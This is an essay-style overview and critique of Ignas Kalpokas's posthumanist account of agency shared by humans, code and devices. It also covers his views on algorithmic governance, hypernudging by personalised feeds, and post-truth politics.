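# Ignas Kalpokas on agency shared by humans and algorithms

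## Kalpokas's work and the ideas it draws on

Ignas Kalpokas is a Lithuanian theorist of media and politics at Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas. He received his doctorate from the University of Nottingham in 2015. Vytautas Magnus University's staff record, *Kalpokas, Ignas*, lists him as an associate professor from 2019. He has also taught at LCC International University in Lithuania. His research covers media theory, disinformation and the social effects of technology, and much of it is about how people interact with algorithms.

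Kalpokas argues that agency, the capacity to act or make a difference, belongs to mixtures of people, software, data, devices and the natural world rather than to individuals. He also argues that the self-governing individual of liberal political thought was a fiction well before smartphones. He works within posthumanism, a tradition that overlaps heavily with new materialism, and applies it to online platforms and algorithms.

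### The liberal subject

The individual whom Kalpokas calls a fiction is usually known as the liberal subject, a separate, rational person who governs their own conduct and is responsible for the resulting choices. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes and John Locke derived legitimate government from a contract among such individuals. Much of public life works as if this picture were true, though few people now defend it in its pure form.

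A contract binds its signatories because they chose to sign. Criminal courts ask what the accused meant to do. They excuse some people who acted under duress or could not understand what they were doing, which makes sense only if other defendants could have chosen differently. Economists who defend markets usually treat a purchase as evidence of what the buyer wants. Elections similarly confer authority because each ballot should express a judgement the voter reached for themselves. If the want or judgement came from somewhere other than the person, the purchase and the ballot are still valid, but it is less clear what they justify.

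These institutions need a workable distinction between influence that leaves a choice with the person and influence that takes it away, but they don't need people to be free of all influence. For example, judges set aside contracts that someone signed under undue pressure, and regulators punish misleading advertising. Posthumanist critics doubt that there was ever a separate chooser for this distinction to protect.

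One criticism of the liberal subject, the idea of a person as rational and self-governing, is that it is false. Kalpokas (2021), in *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman*, describes human self-mastery as a figment, which digital media have eroded but which was always illusory. Another criticism is that the idea has done harm. Rosi Braidotti, a philosopher and one of the best-known posthumanists, wrote in 2022 that the ideal of "the Man of reason" helped to build hierarchies of sex and race in which whole groups counted as less than fully human. A liberal can accept most of Braidotti's history and still reject Kalpokas's conclusion. Many of the women who demanded the vote argued that they too were rational and self-governing, and that argument depends on the liberal subject.

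### Posthumanism and transhumanism

Posthumanists deny that humans are separate from everything else or superior to it. In *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti (2019) describes the posthuman as a convergence of two lines of criticism. The first, posthumanism in a narrow sense, is criticism of the humanist ideal of Man. The second, postanthropocentrism, is criticism of the ranking of humans above everything else.

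Anthropocentrism can mean treating humans as the centre of explanation, of value, or of both. Someone could believe that only human welfare ultimately matters and still think that human behaviour cannot be explained without bacteria, buildings and software. So an argument against anthropocentric explanation is not by itself an argument against anthropocentric ethics, though posthumanist writers often reject both.

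The case against separateness draws partly on biology. Donna Haraway, a theorist of science whom Cord (2022) quotes, writes that neither biology nor philosophy still supports the notion of independent organisms that sit in environments. She holds that living things always become what they are together with others. The philosopher Francesca Ferrando applies this idea to action and describes a move "from human agency to agential networks". Wilde and Sylvia (2024) use her passage in *Introduction* to open a journal issue on posthumanism and media studies.

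Posthumanism is easily confused with transhumanism, the project of using technology to lengthen lives, sharpen minds and, in its most ambitious form, copy minds into computers. Wilde and Sylvia set their critical posthumanism against the hope of uploading. The two camps differ over what a person is. Anyone who expects to upload a mind must assume it is self-contained enough to leave its body and surroundings and remain the same person. This self-contained mind is roughly the liberal subject. Critical posthumanists agree that people are deeply involved with their machines, but they see this as a reason to doubt that there is a self-contained mind to extract.

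Posthumanists also disagree among themselves about "flat" ontologies, which are accounts of what exists that rank no kind of thing above another in advance. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, reports that posthumanists tend to argue for flat ontologies, and he cites a motto of Braidotti's in support. Kalpokas adopts a flat ontology. Braidotti rejected the idea in 2022, arguing that it sets up false equivalences across species, technologies and organisms.

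### New materialism and the person with a gun

New materialists hold that matter is active and helps to produce events, whereas older theories often treated it as passive until humans acted on it. In *New Materialism*, Dolphijn and van der Tuin (2013) presented this view as an emerging trend in twenty-first-century thought. It developed partly in reaction to the "linguistic turn" of the late twentieth century, when many humanities scholars used mainly language and representation to explain how people become who they are. Braidotti objects to the priority given to language, though she does not dismiss it, and insists that matter organises itself and exists whether or not anyone represents it. She also counts software as matter. When banks and clinics turn their records into code, she sees one material arrangement replacing another, with storage and algorithms in place of paper.

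Much of this goes back to Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, who held that mind and matter are two attributes of a single substance. In the tradition that follows him, an affect is a change in a body's power to act, caused by an encounter with something else, such as a cup of coffee or a buzzing phone. An affect need not be a feeling.

Four writers supply most of the vocabulary for agency in this literature.

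- For Braidotti, people, animals, landscapes and technologies share a capacity to affect and be affected, and each becomes a particular individual only through the others it encounters.
- Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, held that people and artefacts act in association, and the editors who introduce Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* explain that an artefact can play a part comparable to a person's without thinking or deciding.
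- Karen Barad, a feminist theorist with a training in physics, denies that agency is an attribute at all and calls it a "doing", in a 2003 passage that Ruvalcaba de la Garza, in *Karen Barad, "Posthumanist Performativity"*, quotes.
- The political theorist Jane Bennett, in an interview with Khan (2013), *Agency, Nature and Emergent Properties*, said that a human and a stone do differ but that neither has real agency alone, because its locus is always a collective of humans and nonhumans.

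Barad's position is the most radical of these. Latour can start with a person and a thing that meet and change each other, but Barad thinks separate individuals, with definite boundaries and properties, take shape only within such relations.

Latour's best-known example is a person holding a gun. According to the essay *A Feel for Things*, he concluded that the agency emerges from the person and the gun together. In *Pandora's Hope* he rejected both slogans in the public debate, the one that guns kill people and the one that people kill people, which treats the gun as a neutral tool, as good or bad as whoever holds it.

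Suppose someone is angry enough to want to hurt a rival. Unarmed, the person plans a beating. After picking up a gun, the person could kill the rival and may now plan to do so. FutureLearn, an online course provider, explains in Latour's terms that the combination of person and gun translates the original "program of action" into a new one. Both the person and the gun are different together than they are apart. The shooting belongs to the combination in the sense that neither of them, described alone, included that action.

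Latour applied the same analysis to more ordinary objects. A speed bump changes a driver's reason for slowing down from protecting other people to protecting the car's suspension. In his discussion of seat belts, Latour imagines a policeman watching a driver and a car that together obey the law. The policeman cannot tell from outside whether the driver's habit or the car's wiring is the reason.

These cases arguably show less than they seem to. Hardly anyone needs to deny that guns, bumps and sensors all affect what happens. The examples do not settle whether that is enough for agency or whether agency also requires an intention. The gun case is strongest when the person's goal shifts. Someone who has planned a murder for weeks and buys a gun to carry it out already had the goal, so the old description of a human using a tool still seems to fit fairly well.

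### Datafication and algorithmic governance

Kalpokas's own cases come from digital life and depend on datafication, which means turning behaviour and surroundings into data that someone can analyse and act on. Unlike a paper map, a map on a phone can record where, when and how fast its user travelled, and the company that runs it can use that record to predict traffic or sell advertising.

Kalpokas contrasts today's advertising with the account of the media scholar Dallas Smythe, who argued in 1981 that broadcasters sell their audiences to advertisers as a commodity. Television companies sold audiences in bulk, as predictable numbers of viewers at predictable hours. Advertisers now target particular users for their personal characteristics, often through automated auctions. Sensors and devices collect data constantly rather than at fixed hours, and the analysis shapes what each user sees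 next. Kalpokas recalls the *New Yorker* cartoon in which one dog tells another that on the internet nobody knows you're a dog, and writes that today the dog's breed, age and daily walks would be known at once. He adds that what a company knows about one individual rests on correlations across a great many others, so personalisation never fully separates a person from the group.

Online platforms collect much of this data. Kalpokas follows Nick Srnicek, a theorist of digital capitalism, in defining platforms as digital infrastructures that let two or more groups interact, such as customers and advertisers. Each new user makes a platform more valuable to the others. This attracts more people, whose activity supplies more data.

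Algorithmic governance is the use of such data and the design of digital surroundings to steer behaviour. In the publisher's summary of Kalpokas's *Algorithmic Governance* (2019), the practice ranges from nudging people towards predetermined outcomes to structuring their behaviour outright through digital architecture. An app might nudge users by listing one option first, or structure their behaviour by offering no other option. According to *Black Box*, an Algorithmic Governance Research Network podcast on which Kalpokas discussed the book, algorithms help to determine what news people see, whether they get credit, whether they are hired and, for many platform workers, whether they lose their jobs. The terminology is unsettled, and other scholars discuss much of the same subject as algorithmic power, algorithmic regulation or surveillance capitalism.

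The book's main contrast is between governance by design and law, and Latour's speed bump illustrates the difference. A legislator who sets a speed limit relies on drivers to know the rule, weigh the penalty and decide whether to comply. Some speed anyway, and some contest the fine. An engineer who builds a speed bump can do without most of that, since the bump works even on drivers who have never heard of the limit. Law in this sense presupposes something like the liberal subject, but governance by design can work without one. This helps to explain why a theorist who doubts that the liberal subject exists would take an interest in such governance.

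### The works in order

The earliest book listed in Kalpokas's author note from his publisher is *Creativity and Limitation in Political Communities* (2017). Two more followed in 2019: *A Political Theory of Post-Truth*, on politics in which factual truth has lost much of its authority, and *Algorithmic Governance*, on regulation by data and code.

Kalpokas (2020) then turned to method in *Agglomerations, Relationality, and In-betweenness*, where he asks how to study digital communication once humans are no longer the main reference point for research. "Agglomeration" is his own word for a mixture of humans and other things. *Towards an affective philosophy of the digital* (2021) uses Spinoza to interpret technologically enhanced life and locates agency in flows of affect. In *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman*, published in September 2021, Kalpokas treats people and their surroundings as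 permanently "beta", open to constant testing and revision like unfinished software. He wrote significant parts of the book in a Lithuanian village during the lockdown of spring 2020.

The later volumes are joint work with Julija Kalpokienė, a lawyer at the same university. A bookseller's author page, Lesehits' *Ignas Kalpokas*, lists her fields as intellectual property, technology and data protection law, and also includes the pair's *Technological Governance and Escapism in Times of Accelerated Change*. *Intelligent and Autonomous* (Kalpokas and Kalpokienė, 2023), a collection they edited, concerns the mismatch between human values and the values inherent in an increasingly technological world. Boychenko, who reviewed it, found in it possible approaches to regulating technology to preserve fundamental human values. Most recently, *Societies at an AI Crossroads* (Kalpokas and Kalpokienė,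 2025) examines the choices societies face over AI in fields from education and creative work to war and the settlement of space.

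## Agency as a property of mixtures, not of persons

Kalpokas attributes agency to agglomerations, and in the introduction to *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman* he lists their main components: humans, code (including algorithms), data, devices, networks and other infrastructure, the signals that travel through networks, the natural environment, and mental constructs such as ideas and identities. He adds that a complete list is hardly possible.

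Agglomerations are defined by being both complex and hybrid. They are complex because each element shapes at least one other and is shaped by at least one other. They are hybrid because their elements differ in nature. Some are tangible and others intangible, some are natural and others artificial, and some exist only in people's imaginations.

The first mark requires an element to shape something and be shaped by something, but the two things can be different. A late frost can kill a gardener's seedlings while the gardener does nothing to the frost, and both can belong to one agglomeration as long as something else in it affects the frost. The definition is so easy to satisfy that it is hard to tell where an agglomeration ends. A phone, for example, depends on a mast, the mast on a power station, and the power station on a gas field.

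### Agglomeration and assemblage

Most posthumanists call such mixtures assemblages. Kalpokas avoids the word because he thinks it carries "too much intentionality". In his view, an assemblage requires an act of assembling, or at least an intention to assemble, whereas an agglomeration can form spontaneously.

This complaint fits the English word better than the concept behind it. The concept comes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose *A Thousand Plateaus* appears in the bibliography of Kalpokas's book. Their word was *agencement*, which means something like an arrangement or a layout, and translators chose "assemblage" for it. In one of their best-known examples of unlike things working together, a male wasp pollinates an orchid while trying to mate with its flower, which resembles a female wasp. Nobody put the wasp and the orchid together, and neither intends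 the pollination that results.

Kalpokas has a small point, since *agencement* comes from a verb for fitting things together. Manuel DeLanda, whose *Assemblage Theory* is in the same bibliography, notes that the French noun covers both the action and its result. But his objection to the English translation is nearly the reverse of Kalpokas's, because he thinks "assemblage" suggests a finished product and leaves out the process. So the new word prevents a misunderstanding without adding much to the theory. It also has a drawback. Many digital mixtures do have assemblers, such as the engineers who choose which signals a social media company's ranking system uses, and a word that stresses spontaneity makes them easier to overlook.

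### A village in lockdown

Kalpokas's own example is the coronavirus lockdown in Lakštučiai, the village where he wrote part of the book. He taught live online classes while looking after three small children whose school and nursery had closed. The family relied on their internet connection and devices for work and even for food, since almost anything could be delivered. The weather was unpredictable, and frost could destroy what people had grown. After this, he writes, a flat ontology "makes immediate sense".

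He does not go through the elements one by one, but his description makes it possible to say roughly what each of them did:

- The virus made it dangerous to gather, and the authorities responded by closing schools.
- The children needed care during the hours when his students expected a class.
- The connection carried the class, which could not go ahead without it.
- The devices and software let teacher and students into each other's homes, kitchen noises included.
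- The delivery services brought food that the family would otherwise have had to fetch.
- The frost threatened crops whatever anyone had planned.

A timetable could also go on the list, since Kalpokas counts mental constructs as elements and nobody could be late for class without a shared idea of when it begins.

The example is good evidence of dependence. Several of these things had to work for a class to happen, and people who seldom thought about their broadband suddenly had to think about it. But the elements contributed in different ways. The virus led to school closures only because people who understood something about it decided to close the schools.

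Kalpokas also writes that the pandemic turned humans "for the most part, into passive observers" of their comfortable world falling apart, which seems to imply that they were less passive before. If agency had always belonged to the mixture, it is not obvious what humans lost in 2020. He could answer that they lost only an illusion, and he does compare the pandemic to what the philosopher Martin Heidegger called unconcealment, a moment when the true nature of things becomes apparent.

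### Flat ontology and Spinoza

A flat ontology ranks no kind of thing above another in advance, but it allows some things to have more influence than others. Someone who holds one can agree that the government affected Lithuanian schools more than the frost did in 2020. They reject the assumption, made before examining the case, that the teacher is active and the connection is a background condition.

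In *Towards an affective philosophy of the digital*, Kalpokas grounds this view in Spinoza's metaphysics. For Spinoza, everything is a way in which a single substance exists, and a mind can understand that substance under the attribute of thought or extension (roughly, taking up space). A person's mind and body are therefore one thing, understood in two ways. Kalpokas treats today's mixtures of people, code and devices as manifestations of the same substance under the same two attributes. He concludes that they are not aberrations, since humans were always embedded in their surroundings. He places agency, and even existence, within the flows of affect that unite the parts of these mixtures.

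Spinoza's idea of a single substance supports part of this view. If a person and a phone are both ways in which one substance exists, the phone does not contaminate something that was once purely human. But the substance includes everything, so it connects the teacher in Lakštučiai to a stone on Mars as much as to his laptop. It therefore cannot explain why agency should belong to one mixture in particular, and that explanation has to come from the flows of affect.

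Spinoza probably did not believe in such flows. In *Was Spinoza a Deleuzian?*, Aktas argues that an affect in Spinoza is a felt change in a particular body's power, together with a change in what that individual desires. His example is grief at his mother's death, which would be unique to him because his relationship with her is unique. The idea of affect as an impersonal flow, prior to any person who feels it, comes from Deleuze, who changed Spinoza's term for his own purposes. Aktas is criticising affect theory in general, but if he is right, Kalpokas's conclusion owes more to Deleuze than to Spinoza. For Spinoza, relations do a great deal to determine what a body can do, but the power that rises or falls always belongs to a body.

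Spinoza's ideas can also be applied to digital life in a way that keeps individuals distinct. Capasso (2022), in *Piattaforme online e polarizzazione politica*, cites Kalpokas's article but takes a different approach, asking how online platforms influence the affects of individuals and groups. She focuses more on relations between people than on people in isolation. Sharing and following can strengthen a political camp's distrust of its opponents, but on her account the distrust still belongs to people and groups.

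### From relations to agency

Kalpokas's argument, reconstructed from these works, goes roughly as follows:

1. The elements of an agglomeration constitute one another.
2. What each element can do depends on its relations with the others.
3. So agency lies in the relations and not in the separate elements.
4. So research should not start from the human.

The first step is close to Kalpokas's wording in *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman*, and the third is close to the wording of the Spinoza article. The fourth is the central claim of his 2020 article on method, and he applies it to humans as both communicators and audiences. The second step and the two uses of "so" are reconstructions, though he needs something like them to connect the other steps.

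The move from the second step to the third is the weakest, because a capacity can depend on relations and still belong to a person or thing. A key can open a certain door only because of the lock, but the key still has that power, even though it would lose it if the owner changed the lock. Similarly, the teacher in Lakštučiai could teach only while the connection worked, but it doesn't follow that the connection taught, or that the teaching belonged to the relation between them.

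Kalpokas might reply that his elements "constitute" one another, which is more than helping or hindering. If relations make things what they are, no independent thing is left to own the capacity. This is close to Barad's view that separate individuals take shape only within relations, and it would make the third step much easier to accept. But it also makes the first step a very strong claim, which the lockdown example does not support. The teacher, the laptop and the village all existed before they came together, and coming together mostly changed what they could do. The example therefore supports a weaker reading of "constitute" than the conclusion requires.

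Some capacities seem to belong to wholes. A teacher, a video program and a network can hold a live class for thirty people in thirty homes only together, so it is reasonable to credit the class to the combination. But a combination that acts is still a bearer of agency, though larger than a person. Placing agency in the flows between the parts is a different claim, and Kalpokas needs to specify which claim he is making.

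A flat ontology does not settle whether agency belongs to mixtures or to persons either. Graham Harman, a philosopher whose work is also in Kalpokas's bibliography, starts from a flat ontology and insists that objects are more than their relations and effects. One can therefore give people and kettles the same ontological status and still conclude that each has capacities of its own.

### Hornborg and Hayles on where to draw a line

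The anthropologist Alf Hornborg denies that artefacts have agency. In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, Hornborg (2017) argues that scholars need to keep the distinctions between subject and object and between human and nonhuman, and to refine the distinction between sentient and non-sentient things. Without such distinctions, he thinks, they cannot expose exploitative and unsustainable power relations. This charge is awkward for posthumanists because, according to Hornborg (2019) in *Subjects versus Objects*, they tend to present themselves as siding with repressed groups against powerful interests.

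The dispute is partly about fetishism, Karl Marx's term for mistaking relations between people for properties of things, as when money seems to grow by itself. Hornborg says Marxists find the concept emancipatory, while posthumanists find it condescending.

Kalpokas's account of the village shows why this might matter, although Hornborg does not discuss it. Kalpokas mentions the connection, the devices and the delivered food, but not the couriers who had to drive to Lakštučiai during a pandemic so that others could stay at home. Humans are on his list of elements, so a fuller account could easily include the couriers. But a list that treats all its elements alike gives no special reason to ask about the couriers' pay or risk of infection before asking about the router, whereas a distinction between things that can suffer and things that can't does.

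Hornborg's objection is partly about what the word "agency" means. If agency just means making a difference, then what he calls consequences already amount to agency. If distinguishing the two is useful for political criticism, that is a reason to keep the distinction, but it does not prove that artefacts cannot act.

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar and herself a posthumanist, draws the line elsewhere. Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman* credits her 1999 book *How We Became Posthuman* with establishing posthumanism as an alternative to *homo economicus*, the self-interested chooser of economic theory. Kalpokas lists that book in his bibliography but not *Unthought* (2017), where she sets out the relevant position.

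Punday (2018) explains in *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* that Hayles defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Interpretation involves choice, by which she means selecting among alternative courses of action, not free will. A tree chooses in this sense when it turns its leaves towards the sun, but a glacier doesn't, because it cannot pick a sunny valley over a shady one. She therefore counts humans, all other living things and many technical systems as "cognizers", but not material processes or inanimate objects.

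Hayles's claim about technical systems depends on what she means by meaning. In *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain* (2018), a conversation with the theorist Tony Sampson, she borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that the meaning of an action lies in its consequences. For Hayles, a program that does one thing if certain conditions hold and something else if they don't is anticipating consequences, and this is enough for meaning. She thinks computers differ from organisms in other respects, since computers are designed by people for purposes and have no innate drive to survive.

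Latour's speed bump affects drivers without interpreting anything, but his example of a car that checks whether the driver has fastened the seat belt, and responds accordingly, does interpret information in Hayles's minimal sense. Hornborg would presumably class both as non-sentient, and a flat ontology gives no reason in advance to separate them.

Hayles draws this distinction and still holds that people and machines act together. She writes of "cognitive assemblages", such as a military drone together with its pilot, commanders and lawyers. The drone can keep itself level without the pilot's help, and it matters to her account that the drone's systems process information while the air around it does not.

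Hayles's test may let in more devices than most people would expect, since a thermostat also does one thing if the room is cold and another if it is warm. Sampson, who is closer to new materialism, worries that Hayles keeps too much of the computer model of the mind. He doubts that the interpretation of information can account for feelings and moods that spread through a society, as in a mass panic. Mass panic is probably the best kind of case for flows of affect, since people may be frightened before they have worked out what is happening. But panic still spreads only among creatures that can be frightened, so it affects the people in a crowd and not the barriers around them.

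Hayles also complains that a new materialist passage on "force" by the philosopher Elizabeth Grosz is "extremely imprecise" and fails to distinguish kinds of force that scientists have studied in detail. One could say much the same about Kalpokas's flows. A student's boredom, a data packet and a cold night all change what something else can do, but by different mechanisms, and calling them all "flows" hides the differences.

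### A claim about method

Kalpokas's best defence may be that flatness is only a rule for research, which tells researchers not to decide in advance which elements matter. A contributor to *Mediatization, polarization, and intolerance (between environments, media, and circulation)* similarly argues that analysts of communication should observe humans and nonhumans on a flat plane, because otherwise their descriptions will be impoverished.

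The rule is sensible and compatible with both objections. A researcher could start by treating all elements alike and then find that only some interpret information and only some can suffer. The rule also avoids the trouble with the third step, because one can recommend paying attention to relations without showing that agency lies in them.

But Kalpokas takes a stronger position than this. He writes that the ontology of the world "has always been flat", which is a claim about the world, not about how to study it. The Spinoza article goes further and places existence itself within affective flows. One can accept the rule without accepting either claim.

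The word "always" causes another difficulty. Kalpokas says that anthropocentrism was wrong all along and that the self was always open to change by its surroundings. Yet he also says that automated data collection, sorting and response have made all this "qualitatively different". In the earlier *Affective Encounters of the Algorithmic Kind* (2019), he described the emergence of "a posthuman turn in politics", but it is not clear how politics could turn posthuman if people had never been separate from their surroundings.

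The two claims are consistent if the first is about what exists and the second is about how it now operates. Germs passed between people long before air travel made them spread farther and faster. Similarly, people may always have depended on their surroundings, but surroundings that collect data and adjust to each person within seconds are new.

This solution limits what the philosophy can explain. If the world was just as flat in 1950, flatness cannot explain how a personalised news feed differs from a newspaper. The explanation has to come from the technology and the people who build and pay for it. Digital examples are also poor evidence for a claim about what has always been true. They show that people now depend heavily on code and data, which a defender of the liberal subject could accept as a recent misfortune. Kalpokas needs older cases to support the historical claim, and the frost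 in the village is a better example than the internet connection.

### What a researcher would do

In the 2020 article, Kalpokas asks researchers to adopt an "egalitarian framework" and to follow "relational agential flows", which change constantly in many directions and have no linear paths of causation. Kalpokas (2021) calls this approach "immersive methodology" in *The Posthuman*, the final chapter of *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman*. The name suggests that researchers should include themselves in what they study, as he does when he writes about his own lockdown.

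Suppose a researcher wants to know how a false story spread online. In a conventional study, they might ask what the author intended and what the audience believed. Following Kalpokas, they would presumably begin with how the story circulated, looking at how the ranking system placed the post, when phones displayed a notification, what mood readers were in, and how their reactions became data that changed who saw the story next. This could well reveal something that interviews would miss.

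It is less clear how to tell a major influence from a minor one, or where such a study should stop, since the definition of an agglomeration sets no boundary. Causation is the hardest part. Influence that runs in both directions can still be tested. For example, a platform could switch off personalised ranking for a random half of its users and compare how far the story travels in each group. That experiment isolates one causal path, which fits poorly with a framework that does without linear causation. But without some such comparison, it is hard to see how a researcher could find out that a suspected influence made no difference.

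Kalpokas's empirical work from the same period is more conventional. For *Creating students’ algorithmic selves*, Kalpokas, Sabaliauskaitė and Pegushina (2020) held focus groups with students at an international university in Lithuania. The students seemed unexpectedly casual and cynical about social media, but kept giving it their data and attention in return for satisfaction. The researchers list "agglomeration" among their keywords and conclude that humans and code have a close, constitutive and creative relationship.

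The evidence for this finding covers only the human side of the relationship between students and algorithms, because focus groups record what people say. They can show that students feel indifferent to an algorithm, but not what the algorithm did with their data or how their feeds changed in response. To study the algorithm on equal terms with the students, a researcher would need records of what each student saw and clicked, and social media companies hold most of those.

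## What algorithms and AI do to human choice

Kalpokas had described much the same exchange of data for satisfaction a year before the focus groups, in *Algorithmic governance* (2019). There he compares steering people by code with steering them by law, and argues that code works mainly by pleasing them.

### Steering by code

In *Posthumanistinis etiudas apie algoritminį valdymą*, a chapter-by-chapter discussion of the book, the Lithuanian researcher Aistis Žekevičius (2021) explains that, on Kalpokas's account, law mostly deals with the major interactions and conditions of life, while algorithmic governance works on everyday details and on where people direct their attention. For example, a statute can set who may marry or when a landlord may evict a tenant, but phone software, rather than any statute, determines many times a day which of forty messages a person should read first.

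Code can also steer people without any account of why they act as they do. In a passage from the book quoted by the Algorithmic Governance Research Network, Kalpokas writes that algorithmic governance addresses the effects of problems rather than their causes, collecting as much data as possible to find reliable correlations. To reduce burglaries, for example, a legislator might ask why people steal, while a predictive system would identify the streets and hours in which burglaries cluster and direct patrols there. If the system also scores individuals, someone can face extra police attention because of what people with similar records did. Žekevičius reports that Kalpokas thinks algorithmic crime prevention often conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

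Private companies do much of this regulating. A company can change how it ranks posts overnight without telling anyone, whereas a parliament publishes its laws and voters can replace its members. Tereza Østbø Kuldova, who interviewed Kalpokas for the network's podcast, thinks the same logic is now changing public law. During the pandemic, governments continually imposed and withdrew restrictions in response to real-time data. She argues that law becomes personalised, like a targeted advertisement, and therefore harder to predict.

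Kalpokas also describes a move from discipline to control, a contrast that Deleuze drew in response to the historian Michel Foucault. Schools and barracks discipline people by training them until they follow the rules unprompted. Control can instead change what a person is able to do at each moment, without changing their habits. Deleuze's example, which he took from Guattari, is a city where residents open barriers with an electronic card that may stop working on a given day or between certain hours. A closed barrier still feels like an obstacle, but Kalpokas makes the more distinctive claim that digital steering can feel like getting what one wants.

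### Pleasure and the feed

Žekevičius thinks the chapter on pleasure is probably the strongest and most original part of Kalpokas's *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman*. It argues that companies competing for attention have to satisfy people before they can guide them, because a bored user can close the app and can then no longer be steered. Kalpokas accepts the media critic Neil Postman's view that power has moved from openly controlling people to arranging their pleasures, which makes the world more like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* than George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

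A personalised feed can guide someone in this way without giving a command:

1. One evening, a commuter skips six videos and watches one about a local burglary to the end.
2. The app records how long she watched, at what hour, and what she did next.
3. A model compares her record with those of many other users and predicts that she will stay longer if she sees more crime.
4. The next morning, the feed puts three crime videos near the top, and a gardening video drops out of sight.
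5. She watches two of the three, and the app treats this as evidence that the prediction was right.

Kalpokas (2019), in *Joy to the World*, calls the algorithmic steering of people's choices "hypernudging", a term he takes from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. An ordinary nudge, such as fruit at eye level in a canteen, is the same for everyone, while a hypernudge depends on data about the person and changes as the data change. Kalpokas writes that people end up "freely" choosing an option that political, business or other actors have prescribed.

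"Prescribed" fits an election campaign better than it fits the commuter's feed. The company wanted her to keep watching, but it may not have cared whether she watched videos about crime or gardening, so her interest in crime could have developed without anyone intending it.

The fifth step is also ambiguous. She may have watched the videos because she likes crime stories or because they were at the top of her feed. Kalpokas, in a sentence that Žekevičius quotes, says that this kind of regulation relies on choices which a person "is either known or made to associate with pleasure". A feed can produce the same record of clicks by finding a person's existing taste or by creating a new one, but the effect on the person is different.

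"Pleasure" may be the wrong word for some of this, since few people enjoy hearing about burglaries near their home, and fear can hold attention at least as well as delight. Kalpokas cites research in which emotional political posts drew more likes and comments, but people also comment on things that make them miserable. His argument works better if "satisfaction" includes having fears confirmed, and he sometimes uses the word that way.

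### Matching claims to audiences

The commuter's feed can carry false stories as easily as true ones. Kalpokas uses a similar loop to explain post-truth politics. He defines post-truth as the gradual erasure of the distinction between truth and falsehood, both when politicians speak and when audiences decide which claims to accept. Liars still treat the facts as important, because they hide them, whereas post-truth politics depends on which claims the public prefers.

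Politicians who don't have to stick to the facts can tailor their claims to their audience. Campaigners can use data to learn in advance what different groups hope for and fear, then use software that analyses opinions and emotions in online posts to track each group's response as a story spreads. If one group loses interest, they can rewrite its version of the story without changing the others. A campaign about crime might blame lenient judges in one version and migrants in another. Kalpokas thinks this splintering damages public debate because people no longer have to explain and defend their interpretations to one another.

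Sharing agency with algorithms makes responsibility harder to assign. Campaigners increasingly rely on analysis by proprietary algorithms that they cannot inspect. Kalpokas asks whether politicians still make the choices or whether agency now lies more with the companies that own the code, and he leaves the question open.

Kalpokas doesn't think post-truth is all bad. Voters may not believe an outlandish claim but may still take it as a sign of where a politician stands. He also argues that pleasure is good for people, drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's account of homeostasis, the regulation of life within a range that lets an organism survive and flourish. Positive affects improve bodily functions, so on Kalpokas's account a satisfying falsehood can contribute to well-being. But the definition of homeostasis he quotes from Damasio includes "a projection of life into the future".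 A comforting falsehood about a disease may make someone feel better today and keep them from the treatment they need next month, so it can fail the standard Kalpokas adopts.

The article draws on other people's research and doesn't measure how far tailored stories change people's minds. It cites an estimate that affects, emotions and other unconscious processes make up about 98 per cent of brain activity, with conscious reflection making up the rest. Even if this is right, it shows little about political choice, because much unconscious activity has nothing to do with deciding what to believe, and a few minutes of reflection can settle many questions.

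### Betafication and the data double

In 2021 Kalpokas applied the loop to what people are, as well as what they see. He calls the process that keeps people and their surroundings in permanent beta "betafication". A beta version is software that developers release for users to test under real conditions, and in his account people, too, always have something to debug.

A model built from a user's data, which Kalpokas calls a "data doppelganger", can test the surroundings for the user beforehand. He says this is what personalisation ultimately means. Before the commuter wakes up, software may have scored hundreds of videos against its model of her and rejected most of them. She then opens a feed that looks as though she had already tested it herself. Some digital optimists want such doubles to take over more of people's decisions, but Kalpokas uses the idea as a critical tool.

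A data double is in some ways a poor substitute for a human tester. A volunteer can complain about a program and say what she would have preferred, but the double can only extrapolate from what the commuter and people like her have done. The commuter also never sees the options it ruled out for her.

"Debugging" also implies that somebody has decided what counts as a fault. A company that sells advertising would see a fault in a user who closes the app at nine every evening, though the user may consider this a good habit. Kalpokas writes that life in permanent beta is optimised for particular kinds of interaction, typically those connected with datafication. This suggests that the company usually decides what counts as a fault.

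Kalpokas is less confident about prediction here than he was in 2019. *Joy to the World* says that data can minimise a campaign's risk of missteps, while in the later book he denies that data bring the predictability their promoters promise. Both claims can be true, since it is much easier to predict whether one commuter will watch the next video than what a whole town will believe in a year.

### What is wrong with manipulation

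As Kalpokas reads him, Postman lamented that people were losing their autonomy, partly to amusement and partly to machines whose output they accepted as fact. Kalpokas agrees that the shift happened but says the self-mastery it eroded had been "illusional all the way". This makes his own criticism harder to justify, because if people never governed themselves, it is not clear what they have lost to algorithms. Kalpokas even supplies a defence of hypernudging, the use of personal data to steer people's choices: the data come from their own lives, so the steering may reflect them intimately, perhaps before they understand themselves.

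But in the passage that the Algorithmic Governance Research Network quotes, Kalpokas complains that algorithmic governance objectifies people, turns them into commodities and treats their data footprint as if it were the person.

The best answer his work allows starts from a middle position. In *Agency and the Posthuman Shape of Law*, Kalpokas (2019) rejects human privilege in agency but also denies that algorithms are unconditional masters of human life. Žekevičius considers this refusal of both extremes the book's greatest strength. Even if neither people nor algorithms are masters, one can have more power over the other, and a critic can object to that imbalance without claiming that people were ever fully self-governing. Similarly, a poker player who doesn't control the cards and judges odds badly is still cheated if an opponent secretly sees her hand.

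Simion (2025) argues in *Hypernudging and Predictive Design* that hypernudging redefines autonomy as responding well to a system instead of reflecting and deciding for oneself. His proposed ethics emphasises unequal information and people's ability to deliberate, resist and contest. Drivers can contest a speeding fine because they know about it, but the commuter can't contest the loss of the gardening video because nobody tells her it has gone.

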